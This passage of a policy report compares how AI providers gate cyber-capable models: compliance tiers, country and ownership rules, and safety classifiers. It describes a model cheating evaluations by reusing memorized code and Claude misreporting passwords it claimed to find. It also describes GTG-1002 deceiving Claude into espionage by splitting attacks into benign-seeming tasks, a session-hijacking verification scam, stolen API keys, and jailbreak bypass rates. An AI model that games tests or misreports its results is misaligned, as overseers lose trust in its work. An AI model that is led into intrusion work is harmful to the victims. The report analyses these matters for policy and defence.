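Anthropic requires more proof from Red Team applicants. A testing firm can qualify with one item in its own name, such as a recent credit for reporting a publicly catalogued vulnerability or a recognised testing accreditation. A company's in-house red team, the staff who simulate attacks on it, must provide evidence of the company's security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate, and of the team's skill. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An organisation applying for Specialized Access must show that it is authorised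 to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that the access tiers differ substantially in what they let the model do. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the model made five attempts at each of ten multistage cyber operations. Under ordinary safeguards, Anthropic's filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. A thief could do much less with a stolen Defense login than with a stolen Red Team login, which is a good reason to ask less of Defense applicants.

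Some conduct is prohibited at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approval covers only independent bug hunting and work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service.

Anthropic keeps data from participants in the programme to look for misuse, and by default people review what its automated filters flag. Organisations that are already exempt from data retention for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without having their data kept. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Refused applicants may reapply after seven days.

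The programme became the main way to get Anthropic's strongest cyber model, Mythos 5.2, when it came out on 9 November. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use the model without joining the programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws.

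Of the two security firms from the start of this report, the American one, whose staff share logins, would have to change its habits before it could honestly attest to the controls. It could lie, and faked compliance is a serious problem for any such test, but Anthropic can check some of the controls. Its developer console keeps a workspace switched off until the settings for software keys meet the tier's rules, though Anthropic can't use the console to check whether a company ran background checks. The foreign firm already has the controls and could apply for Defense Access today, but good security may not be enough to get it accepted.

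### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's scheme covers similar work, but its published requirements are less detailed. Its cyber effort is called Daybreak, and Trusted Access for Cyber governs who may use it. OpenAI launched Trusted Access in February with an automated identity check and later added levels for people willing to do more to prove they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

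OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels of access, all built on GPT-5.5. Ordinary users get standard safeguards. Approved defenders get safeguards that allow work such as malware analysis, secure code review and checking that a patch works. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is for specialised work such as red teaming and penetration testing, and OpenAI requires stronger verification and tighter account controls for people who use it. Neither approval for the middle level nor a commercial contract gives access to this model.

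Both individuals and organisations can apply. An organisation identifies itself and a contact person, describes its professional use, and undergoes a government-issued ID check. It promises that its answers are true and must tell OpenAI if they change. OpenAI judges applicants on identity, risk, intended use, and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity for others, which is close to what *Asymmetry by Design* calls criticality.

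An approved organisation may give access only to its own staff with a valid need, and it can't resell that access or build it into products for customers. It may test only systems it owns or has explicit permission to test. If it suspects someone else has used its account, it must tell OpenAI immediately. Approval doesn't by itself bring "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps no record of prompts and answers. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

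OpenAI also makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its approved accounts. If someone uses them in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this are exempt. This liability gives the careless American firm a financial reason to stop sharing logins even if nobody inspects its security beforehand. It has less effect on a firm with few assets to lose, and it doesn't help the victim of an attack.

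A government version of Trusted Access has a narrower purpose. Its users must be doing defensive work for an approved government mission, a government network, or infrastructure that a government has validated as protected, and OpenAI bars them from offensive operations. Contractors can join only for that defensive work, so a defence company couldn't use its government access to secure its own offices.

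In June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited release at the US government's request, and the release didn't follow this application process in any obvious way. The partners who got the model first may well have had excellent security, but they got it early because they were on a list that officials had seen. A firm that met every condition for Trusted Access had no assurance of joining them. For the newest model, the government's wishes seem to have counted for more than the published process.

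### Where country still counts

Neither company's published requirements for these programmes name a nationality that an applicant must have. Country still enters in less direct ways.

In early October Anthropic listed reasons why it might refuse an organisation access. One was the environment in which the organisation operates, including local laws, the risk that someone diverts the model's abilities elsewhere, and "the risk that access could be compelled". By the time Mythos 5.2 came out, Anthropic had removed the list from its description of the programme. Applicants can't tell whether Anthropic stopped using these factors or only stopped publishing them.

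The most serious reason a compliance test has to consider an applicant's country is the risk that a government will compel access. Excellent security would not stop a well-run foreign firm from obeying its government's order to hand over a login. Assessing this risk is more precise than judging by nationality, because it can distinguish a Danish firm from a Russian one and account for an American company's office in a risky country. But a firm can't remove the risk by improving its practices, so the promise that anyone can qualify by meeting the requirements is not quite true for applicants in some countries.

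Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the model's abilities. This reason could count against an American contractor as easily as a foreign one. It concerns what happens to the model's output, so it fits the argument for judging applicants by their conduct.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, with the US government. In October it said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, "both in the US and internationally", which suggests that location still limited who could qualify. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, said that only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but it would fit with ENISA and the UK's AI Security Institute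 not getting that version. Existing Glasswing members need no new approval for the models they already use.

Anthropic also does not treat nationality as irrelevant to AI in general. When it announced Glasswing, it argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in the technology. That view is compatible with wanting a Canadian maintainer to have the model, but it makes Anthropic an imperfect example of the compliance position.

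OpenAI's terms forbid using its services to help "any sanctioned entities", and governments often impose sanctions by country. OpenAI doesn't spell out the risk considerations in its review, but they could also include where an applicant is based. Its identity check will often reveal a person's citizenship. The terms neither make citizenship a ground for refusal nor rule it out.

### Discretion behind the published requirements

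Critics can fairly say that much of this is discretion presented as requirements. When Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, outsiders had no standard to meet, so it made sense to ask for a favour. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying favours applicants with contacts, and contacts are little evidence of whether an applicant protects its logins.

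If applicants don't know the requirements, the incentive argument fails. A country test has an advantage here because applicants can usually predict the result, even if it is unfair.

Anthropic's October changes answered much of this objection. A small testing firm can now look up what evidence it needs, gather it, and expect an answer within weeks. Decisions still involve some discretion, since Anthropic warns that having the right evidence doesn't guarantee approval. Discretion is greatest for Specialized Access, where the published requirements are general and the US government takes part in the decision. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer throughout. It tells applicants that approval "is not automatic" but doesn't say how much weight it gives to identity, risk or intended use.

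In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's public forum, an applicant who claimed to be a security researcher at a large company described being refused after passing the identity check. The refusal message said that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Support staff reportedly had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic's programme had accepted the same person at once. This is a single unconfirmed story, and the cause may have been a software fault, as the applicant believed. It still shows how someone can fail a compliance test without being told what else they need to do. Hurel's demand for published criteria and some recourse for people who are excluded is aimed at this problem.

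Providers should probably keep some discretion. If a provider published every signal it uses to spot a fake security firm, criminals could set up one that avoids them. The provider could keep those signals secret and still publish the substantive requirements, tell a refused applicant which one it failed, and let someone else review the decision.

### Who can afford to comply

Large firms can more easily afford compliance. A bank already has certificates, managed devices, background checks and staff to handle the paperwork. A three-person security firm may have to buy or build most of these. The ranking in *Asymmetry by Design* also favors large firms by giving weight to market share and revenue, although its reason is that a break-in at a large supplier harms more people. OpenAI's unlimited liability will also burden small firms more.

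A citizenship test would spare the small American firm most of these costs, but it would shut out the small Canadian firm no matter how much that firm was willing to spend.

Anthropic has made some allowance for small organisations. A testing firm without the usual accreditations can apply for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and one recent piece of evidence such as a redacted report or a client reference. Defense Access requires less and is open to people on an ordinary paid plan. Small organisations can also benefit without joining, because an approved firm with permission to serve clients can use the model to test a clinic's systems, for example, and give the clinic a finished report. *Asymmetry by Design* proposed a similar service for utilities.

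The model itself has become about two thirds cheaper. Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it announced the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers another $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers. The fund is starting with a small number of larger grants, so volunteers who maintain a minor but widely used program may have to wait.

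Money doesn't solve the problem for people who work alone. A freelance researcher who has reported flaws responsibly for twenty years can get Defense Access but not the Red Team tier, which covers exploit development, because only organisations can apply for it. A new employee at an approved testing firm could therefore use model capabilities that Anthropic withholds from the freelancer.

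## The case for judging applicants by country, and whether country predicts misuse

Supporters of country tests mainly argue that a government could force a firm to hand over its access, a risk that compliance tests can't remove. They also argue that courts can't punish offenders in some countries, that a capable intelligence service can pass any test done on paper, and that a government can impose a country rule within hours.

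### What a government can demand

The usual example is China. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) reads, in a rough translation: "Any organization or citizen shall support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work". Organizations and citizens must do this in accordance with the law and keep secret what they learn about the work.

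Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to require organisations and citizens to help them. Other articles allow officers with the required papers to question people, examine a firm's files, and requisition its premises and communications equipment. Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to fifteen days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime.

Suppose a Chinese security firm honestly obtained access to a model that writes exploits. An officer could tell the firm to run the model against a target he chose, or to hand over the flaws it had already found in an American product. OpenAI requires customers to report a misused account at once, but the firm would break Chinese law by reporting this. The provider would see only an approved customer doing the kind of work it was approved to do.

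It isn't clear how far the duty goes. WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* points out that the law never defines obstruction or separates it from a failure to help, so a firm that is slow to help can't know whether it is committing an offence. The law does require agencies to respect human rights, and it lets people report or sue officers who exceed their powers, but those rights help a firm only if some authority is willing to rule against the intelligence services.

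China's government probably had much of this power before 2017. According to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, the law codified existing practice and added new principles. Other governments may have similar power without a published law, so a provider can't measure the risk by reading statutes.

The word "citizen" in Article 7 gives some support to a passport test. The article makes no exception for citizens who live abroad, so it appears to cover the analyst in Munich from the start of this report, who has a Chinese passport and an American green card. But the Chinese government has much more power over someone with a home, a job or relatives in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that used Claude to find and recruit informants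 among Uyghurs in Syria, looking for people with family still in Xinjiang. Relatives there are just as useful for pressuring someone who has since become an American citizen.

### Courts, front companies and emergencies

A compliance test relies partly on the threat of later punishment. OpenAI's customers must cover the company's costs if someone misuses their accounts, but that does little to deter a hacker in Russia or China, and the United States has no extradition treaty with either country. The provider can close the account and warn others, but that may come too late. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned him, but the ban did not shut down the system because it ran local models on local machines.

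This is a good reason to treat countries differently if they won't prosecute or extradite. It doesn't apply to Canada or Denmark, where the authorities would normally cooperate.

An intelligence service could also set up a real security company with real staff and certificates. Even criminals, who have less money and patience, can beat some checks. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 sent people to a fake verification page that passed their details to a genuine identity check. The victims completed the check, and the group took over the verified session.

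But a front company in Delaware or Dublin would also pass a country test. The argument favours country tests only where a company's country is harder to fake than its compliance, and that depends on how thoroughly the provider traces the company's owners. If the provider checks both, the service has to fake its compliance as well as its country.

One argument for judging applicants by country is that it is faster in an emergency. A government can name countries in a one-page letter, but would need months to assess the security of thousands of customers. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives an export lawyer's defence of the June order, which is that when officials fear a jailbreak has given foreigners access to dangerous abilities, the cautious step is to stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. Loveless calls the government's case persuasive,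 but adds that export law has barely begun to settle who decides, and on what evidence, for models that change every week.

The June order ended up shutting out everybody, which counts against the claim that country rules are quick to apply. A country rule is quick only if the provider already has the information it depends on. Most providers have a business customer's registered address, but few know the citizenship of its staff.

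The provider of a hosted model can also act faster by suspending the model for all users, which requires no information about anyone, and then restoring it to the customers it knows best. That would deal with the emergency, and officials could debate afterwards who should wait longest.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Developers already restrict access by country without a government order. By September 2025 Anthropic had closed its commercial services to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A company can get around a rule about where it is based by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere. The Decoder cited a *Financial Times* report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were being used to get American technology.

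Anthropic tried to close this gap on 4 September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations whose owners control them from places where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, "regardless of where they operate". The bar covers any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

The Munich analyst's passport doesn't matter under this rule. She could keep using Claude if her employer's Singapore parent had Singaporean owners, but if a Shanghai company turned out to own the parent, everyone at the German firm would lose access, including any Americans.

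Anthropic justified the rule mainly by arguing that companies under authoritarian control can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and would struggle to refuse, regardless of where they operate or what their employees want. A subsidiary might therefore use Claude to build something that ends up serving a hostile military. It might also use distillation to build a rival model and compete with American and allied companies.

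Competition is a weaker reason for a security rule. A Chinese-owned company that sells a good chatbot in Singapore may take customers from Anthropic without attacking anyone. Business Standard writes that most past trade restrictions justified by security were really mercantilist, but that it is too soon to assume the same about AI. Anthropic has an interest in keeping Chinese rivals weak, but the compulsion argument still has to be judged on the evidence.

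The rule also covers all of Anthropic's services, so a Shanghai-owned restaurant chain in Toronto can't use Claude to write its menus, even though this would give Chinese intelligence little of value. The compulsion argument is much stronger for a model such as Mythos 5, because one borrowed login could give a state many working exploits.

The 50% line is easy to apply, but a parent company could easily get round it by cutting its stake to 49% and keeping control through the board. Anthropic's wider wording about control would still cover that case, but somebody would have to investigate the company and judge whether the parent still controls it.

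### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic detected the kind of operation such rules are meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

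The operators built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it to ordinary penetration-testing tools such as network scanners and password crackers. After a person entered a target, the system split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

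Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People made a few decisions, such as whether to begin the break-in and which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second.

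Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It claimed to have found passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

The campaign supports the view that states will go to some trouble to use American models for espionage. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by three Anthropic researchers, scored 832 banned accounts on how much AI had helped with the harm, and GTG-1002 got the maximum of 100. Dozens of medium-risk users had used about as many attack techniques, but GTG-1002 differed in how its operators had Claude chain the techniques together.

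This case is weaker evidence that country rules work. Anthropic had already closed its services to users in China, but the group still used Claude. Anthropic doesn't explain how the group got its accounts, or what evidence ties the group to the Chinese state. Since Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, outsiders largely have to trust its attribution.

The campaign also doesn't show that a spy can pass a serious compliance test. The operators lied to the model in their prompts, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they had to prove their employment to a person. Programmes like those Anthropic and OpenAI now run would have required identity documents and, at the higher levels, evidence of a real business. GTG-1002 didn't have to forge or buy these, though a state probably could.

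### Where the reported misuse comes from

GTG-1002 is a single case, which is not enough to support a claim about whole countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) covered a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea, a large extortion operation, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written with AI. Of these, only the North Korean scheme was clearly the work of a hostile country.

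By a rough count, Anthropic's September 2026 report describes 31 cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in its chapters on cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance and conventional weapons. The table groups them by where Anthropic places the users or their sponsors.

| Where Anthropic places the users or sponsors | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| China | 8 | Surveillance of dissidents; software for suppressing air defences |
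| Russia | 5 | Espionage against Ukraine; a drone swarm |
| Iran | 5 | State propaganda; tools for spying on Iranians |
| Yemen | 1 | Guided rockets and missiles |
| France, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Mali, Kenya and Bangladesh | 6 (one each) | Fake news sites for hire; fake human-rights reports |
| An Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor | 1 | Profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf |
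| No country given, only a language or movement | 5 | Russian-speaking criminals; a French-speaking hacktivist |

China, Russia and Iran account for 18 of the 31 cases, even though Anthropic offers its services in none of them. Five of the six weapons cases come from China or Russia, and eight of the ten surveillance cases from China or Iran. The distillation cases, which the table leaves out, would add to China's total. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. Country therefore seems to help predict state espionage, surveillance and weapons work.

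An applicant's country predicts crime and influence operations sold for money much less well. A French advertising agency called LKM used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, taking whichever political side its customers wanted. An Istanbul technology company ran roughly a thousand fake social media accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic also traced an operation to United Arab Emirates officials, who planned to have two people read ghost-written testimony at the UN Human Rights Council.

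A rule aimed at China, Russia and Iran would have let all three operations through. Limiting access to a small group of trusted countries would have stopped some of them. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) described American strategists who wanted to keep the most advanced AI within a small group of allies, such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and to leave out Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. That group might well have included France, in which case the French agency would still have had access.

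The French-speaking hacktivist is the hardest case for any country test. Over a month, this person targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and broke into at least 14, using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. To the provider, the requests seemed to come from the keys' legitimate owners, so a country test would have checked the owners' nationality instead of the hacktivist's.

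One person could do this because Claude did much of the work. CyberScoop summed up Anthropic's findings as AI removing the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. If so, an applicant's lack of government backing is less reassuring than it used to be.

Insiders pose a similar problem. Winter-Levy mentions the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information. Twitter was an American company and would have passed a test based on where a company is headquartered.

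None of the 31 cases shows a government forcing an honest customer to hand over its access, which is the harm predicted in the compulsion argument. State bodies and their contractors got their own accounts. Cases of compulsion may be absent because Anthropic had barred the firms most exposed to it, or because a firm under a secrecy order would leave few traces. The argument may still be right, but for now it rests on the powers governments have, with little direct evidence that they have used them on AI customers.

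### Why the counts can mislead

Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so a Russian intelligence operation is more likely to be included than a teenager in Leeds who uses Claude to steal passwords. None of the 31 cases is set in the United States, which would be surprising if the list were a representative sample of misuse.

Detection also depends on who is looking, so countries that attract fewer investigators will have fewer detected cases. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group, and it found the Kenyan case after OpenAI warned it about repeat offenders there.

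Careless users are easier to trace to a country. The Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for. A more disciplined group would have left less evidence, so its misuse might be counted under another country or not counted.

What counts as misuse depends partly on who the user is. A Chinese researcher broke Anthropic's rules by using Claude to plan attacks on air defences. RUSI mentions claims that AI models also supported the American operation to extract Nicolás Maduro from Venezuela. A report on misuse would not include military use that the provider permits.

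The largest gap in this evidence is the number of ordinary users in each country. Eight Chinese cases among 100 users would be a far higher rate of misuse than eight among a million. Anthropic's ban on access from China and Russia also distorts the comparison, because anyone who uses Claude from there must already be willing to break its rules. Even among these users, much of the use is ordinary. Of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the Russian drone developers, eight were used only for normal freelance work.

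An applicant's country can be a strong clue to misuse and still reveal little about that particular applicant. In an invented example, 10,000 companies apply from a hostile country and 20 of them work for spies, while 100,000 apply from elsewhere and 10 of them work for spies. A company from the hostile country is 20 times as likely to work for spies. Barring that country would stop two thirds of the companies working for spies, but it would also refuse 9,980 honest ones.

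The study by Guru and colleagues doesn't show whether country predicts misuse, because they anonymised the 832 accounts and published no breakdown by country. They found that an attacker's technical skill was only a weak guide to the other parts of the risk score. A better guide was whether the attacker used Claude to move between computers inside a network that was already compromised. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. This is a reason to watch what users do, but it can't show that conduct predicts harm better than country does unless Anthropic also publishes misuse rates by country.

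### Which country test holds up best

The compulsion argument also applies to the US, whose government compels companies too, as the June order showed. RUSI notes that Microsoft had already promised European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. China may do something similar to the US. Business Standard reports that the Chinese commerce ministry has discussed banning exports of the country's best models. A Danish company therefore has reason to worry about relying on either country.

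A supporter of country tests can answer that an American provider doesn't need to treat all governments alike, but does need to ask which of them would use its model to attack American or allied systems. American companies can also fight their government in public, whereas Article 7 would require a Chinese firm to keep its government's orders secret. Anthropic took the Defense Department to court, and one of its customers sued over the June order. These differences are real, but they justify a rule against particular governments, with reasons given for each, rather than a rule against everyone who isn't American.

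That was the June order's main fault as a country test. China's intelligence law gives the Chinese government no authority over a Danish hospital, and the hospital's Danish staff have no duty to help Chinese intelligence. If officials fear that China will act through a Danish front company, they should find out who owns the company.

Citizenship is also a poor indicator of whether a state controls an applicant. A passport test would bar a Chinese engineer who has worked in Copenhagen for ten years and has no family left in China. It would admit an American who manages a Beijing-owned company in Delaware, even though her employer can order her to share the model's results. For individuals, citizenship could at most be a reason to ask more about their ties to a government.

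The test that holds up best against these replies is whether a named hostile state controls the organisation. It fits the reason for the rule, because ownership is one of the main ways a government gets its orders obeyed abroad. Anthropic's ownership rule comes fairly close to this test, and an applicant's headquarters and ultimate parent are useful as a quick first check. The provider should also consider where the people with logins work. A Danish company could qualify while its Shanghai office did not, because Chinese officers can enter that office.

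State control is hard to establish, even with extensive evidence. Anthropic could read what the operators in the Uyghur case asked Claude to do, but had only low confidence that they were contractors for Chinese state security rather than officers in it. A provider with only an application form would know far less. The test also doesn't address the French agency, the hacktivist or a stolen key, so the provider would still need requirements on security and conduct.

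Judging applicants by country most hurts honest firms with Chinese owners, whose managers may have no say in who owns them. This harm is easier to defend when the model can write software exploits than when it can only do harmless tasks, such as writing menus.

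## The case for restricting the model instead of the user

The third position in this dispute is to block the dangerous ability for everybody and let everybody use the rest of the model. A restaurant chain that wants Claude to write its menus has no use for software exploits. If a provider can offer a model that won't write exploits for anyone, it doesn't need to ask who owns the chain or how well the chain guards its logins. This position follows naturally from Ronacher's complaint that a model too dangerous for foreigners must also be too dangerous for Americans.

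Restricting the model also helps against attackers whom eligibility tests miss, such as the French-speaking hacktivist with the stolen API keys. A stolen key, or a login stolen from the careless American security firm, is much less useful if the model won't help anyone break in. This protection depends on the block working.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic built its June release partly on this idea. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* calls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "one model with a safety switch". Fable 5, the public version, has filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that when a filter flags a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tells the user.

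Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If so, most people could use the public version without noticing the restriction. But the rate may vary widely between users. A security engineer may trigger a filter every day even if a novelist never does.

### How a classifier blocks a request

The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what the user asks and what the model writes during the conversation. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones, and the classifiers block the last two kinds. Asking for a chain of exploits counts as harmful, while asking the model to find vulnerabilities counts as ambiguous because attackers and defenders both do it.

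Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic adds a safety margin by blocking some requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful.

Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and the provider blocks everything above 60. An attacker who words a request carefully might score 55 and get through. The provider could stop him by widening its margin and blocking everything above 30, but it would then also refuse a programmer whose question about why long inputs crash her program scores 40. Since honest requests far outnumber attacks, most of the extra refusals would fall on honest users.

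Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a minor one may only unlock the probably harmless requests inside it. Anthropic also trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

### The tests after the June order

Anthropic considers the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported a minor one. It reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that, in the rest, the model might give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

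Anthropic then tried the same work on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If that is right, a foreign attacker could have downloaded Kimi and reproduced everything in Amazon's report despite the June order. Blocking a request may also fail to withhold the result, because Opus 4.8 handles the request instead and might find the same flaw.

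These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. It says the government's testers at CAISI thought highly of the safeguards, but it doesn't claim they confirmed the 99% figure or the comparison with other models. R Street Institute also wrote that the technique worked on GPT-5.5, but didn't name anyone who had tested it. The 99% figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier will do against the next one.

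Someone will almost certainly find another jailbreak. AI Village, which has run public tests of AI safeguards at the DEF CON hacker conference, argues in *On Fable and Export Controls* that determined attackers can jailbreak any large language model. A rule requiring perfect resistance therefore could not be applied consistently. Anthropic also thinks full resistance is probably impossible.

Someone has to decide how serious a jailbreak must be before the provider withdraws the model. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same work. But that criterion would also loosen the standard over time, because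 every new open-weight model adds to the existing tools.

### How far open-weight models lag

A foreign user who loses access to an American model can look for a substitute. On 16 June, four days after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by counting the months between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that scores about as well. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in general ability since January. The UK's AI Security Institute tested cyber abilities in July, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6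 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering and exploiting websites. It also had them attack simulated networks from start to finish, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. These networks had no active defenders, so the results may not apply to well-defended companies. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3, the model Z.ai released after GLM-5.2.

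| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leading models since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

A short lag can still mean a large gap in ability when the best models are improving quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a cyber evaluation in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

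GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on at least one test. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights roughly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

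Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside tests are useful here. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) explains that in separate tests on open-source code, the model had used code memorized from training in about 80% of the successful runs examined, so its score may overstate its ability to find new flaws. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it isn't clear how much this distorts the comparison.

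### What a few months are worth

If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model will match what Fable 5 could do in June 2026 between October 2026 and January 2027. An eligibility rule for a hosted model therefore keeps those abilities from excluded users only for a limited time, whether the rule is based on country or compliance. AISI calls this period "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

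A rule that makes defenders wait for access wastes lead time. ENISA's wait of more than three months for Mythos 5 would use up most of a four-month lead.

The lag may also depend partly on what providers do. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, American companies could lengthen the lag by blocking distillation, which one of Fable 5's classifiers is designed to do.

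The substitutes argument also weakens the case for restricting the model. Neither Fable 5's classifiers nor a nationality rule can stop someone who has downloaded another model that writes exploits. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would extend the restriction to open-weight models. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he opposes a general ban on them but wants the government to review them and ban any that fail. He argues that most users get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, and that American law can reach both.

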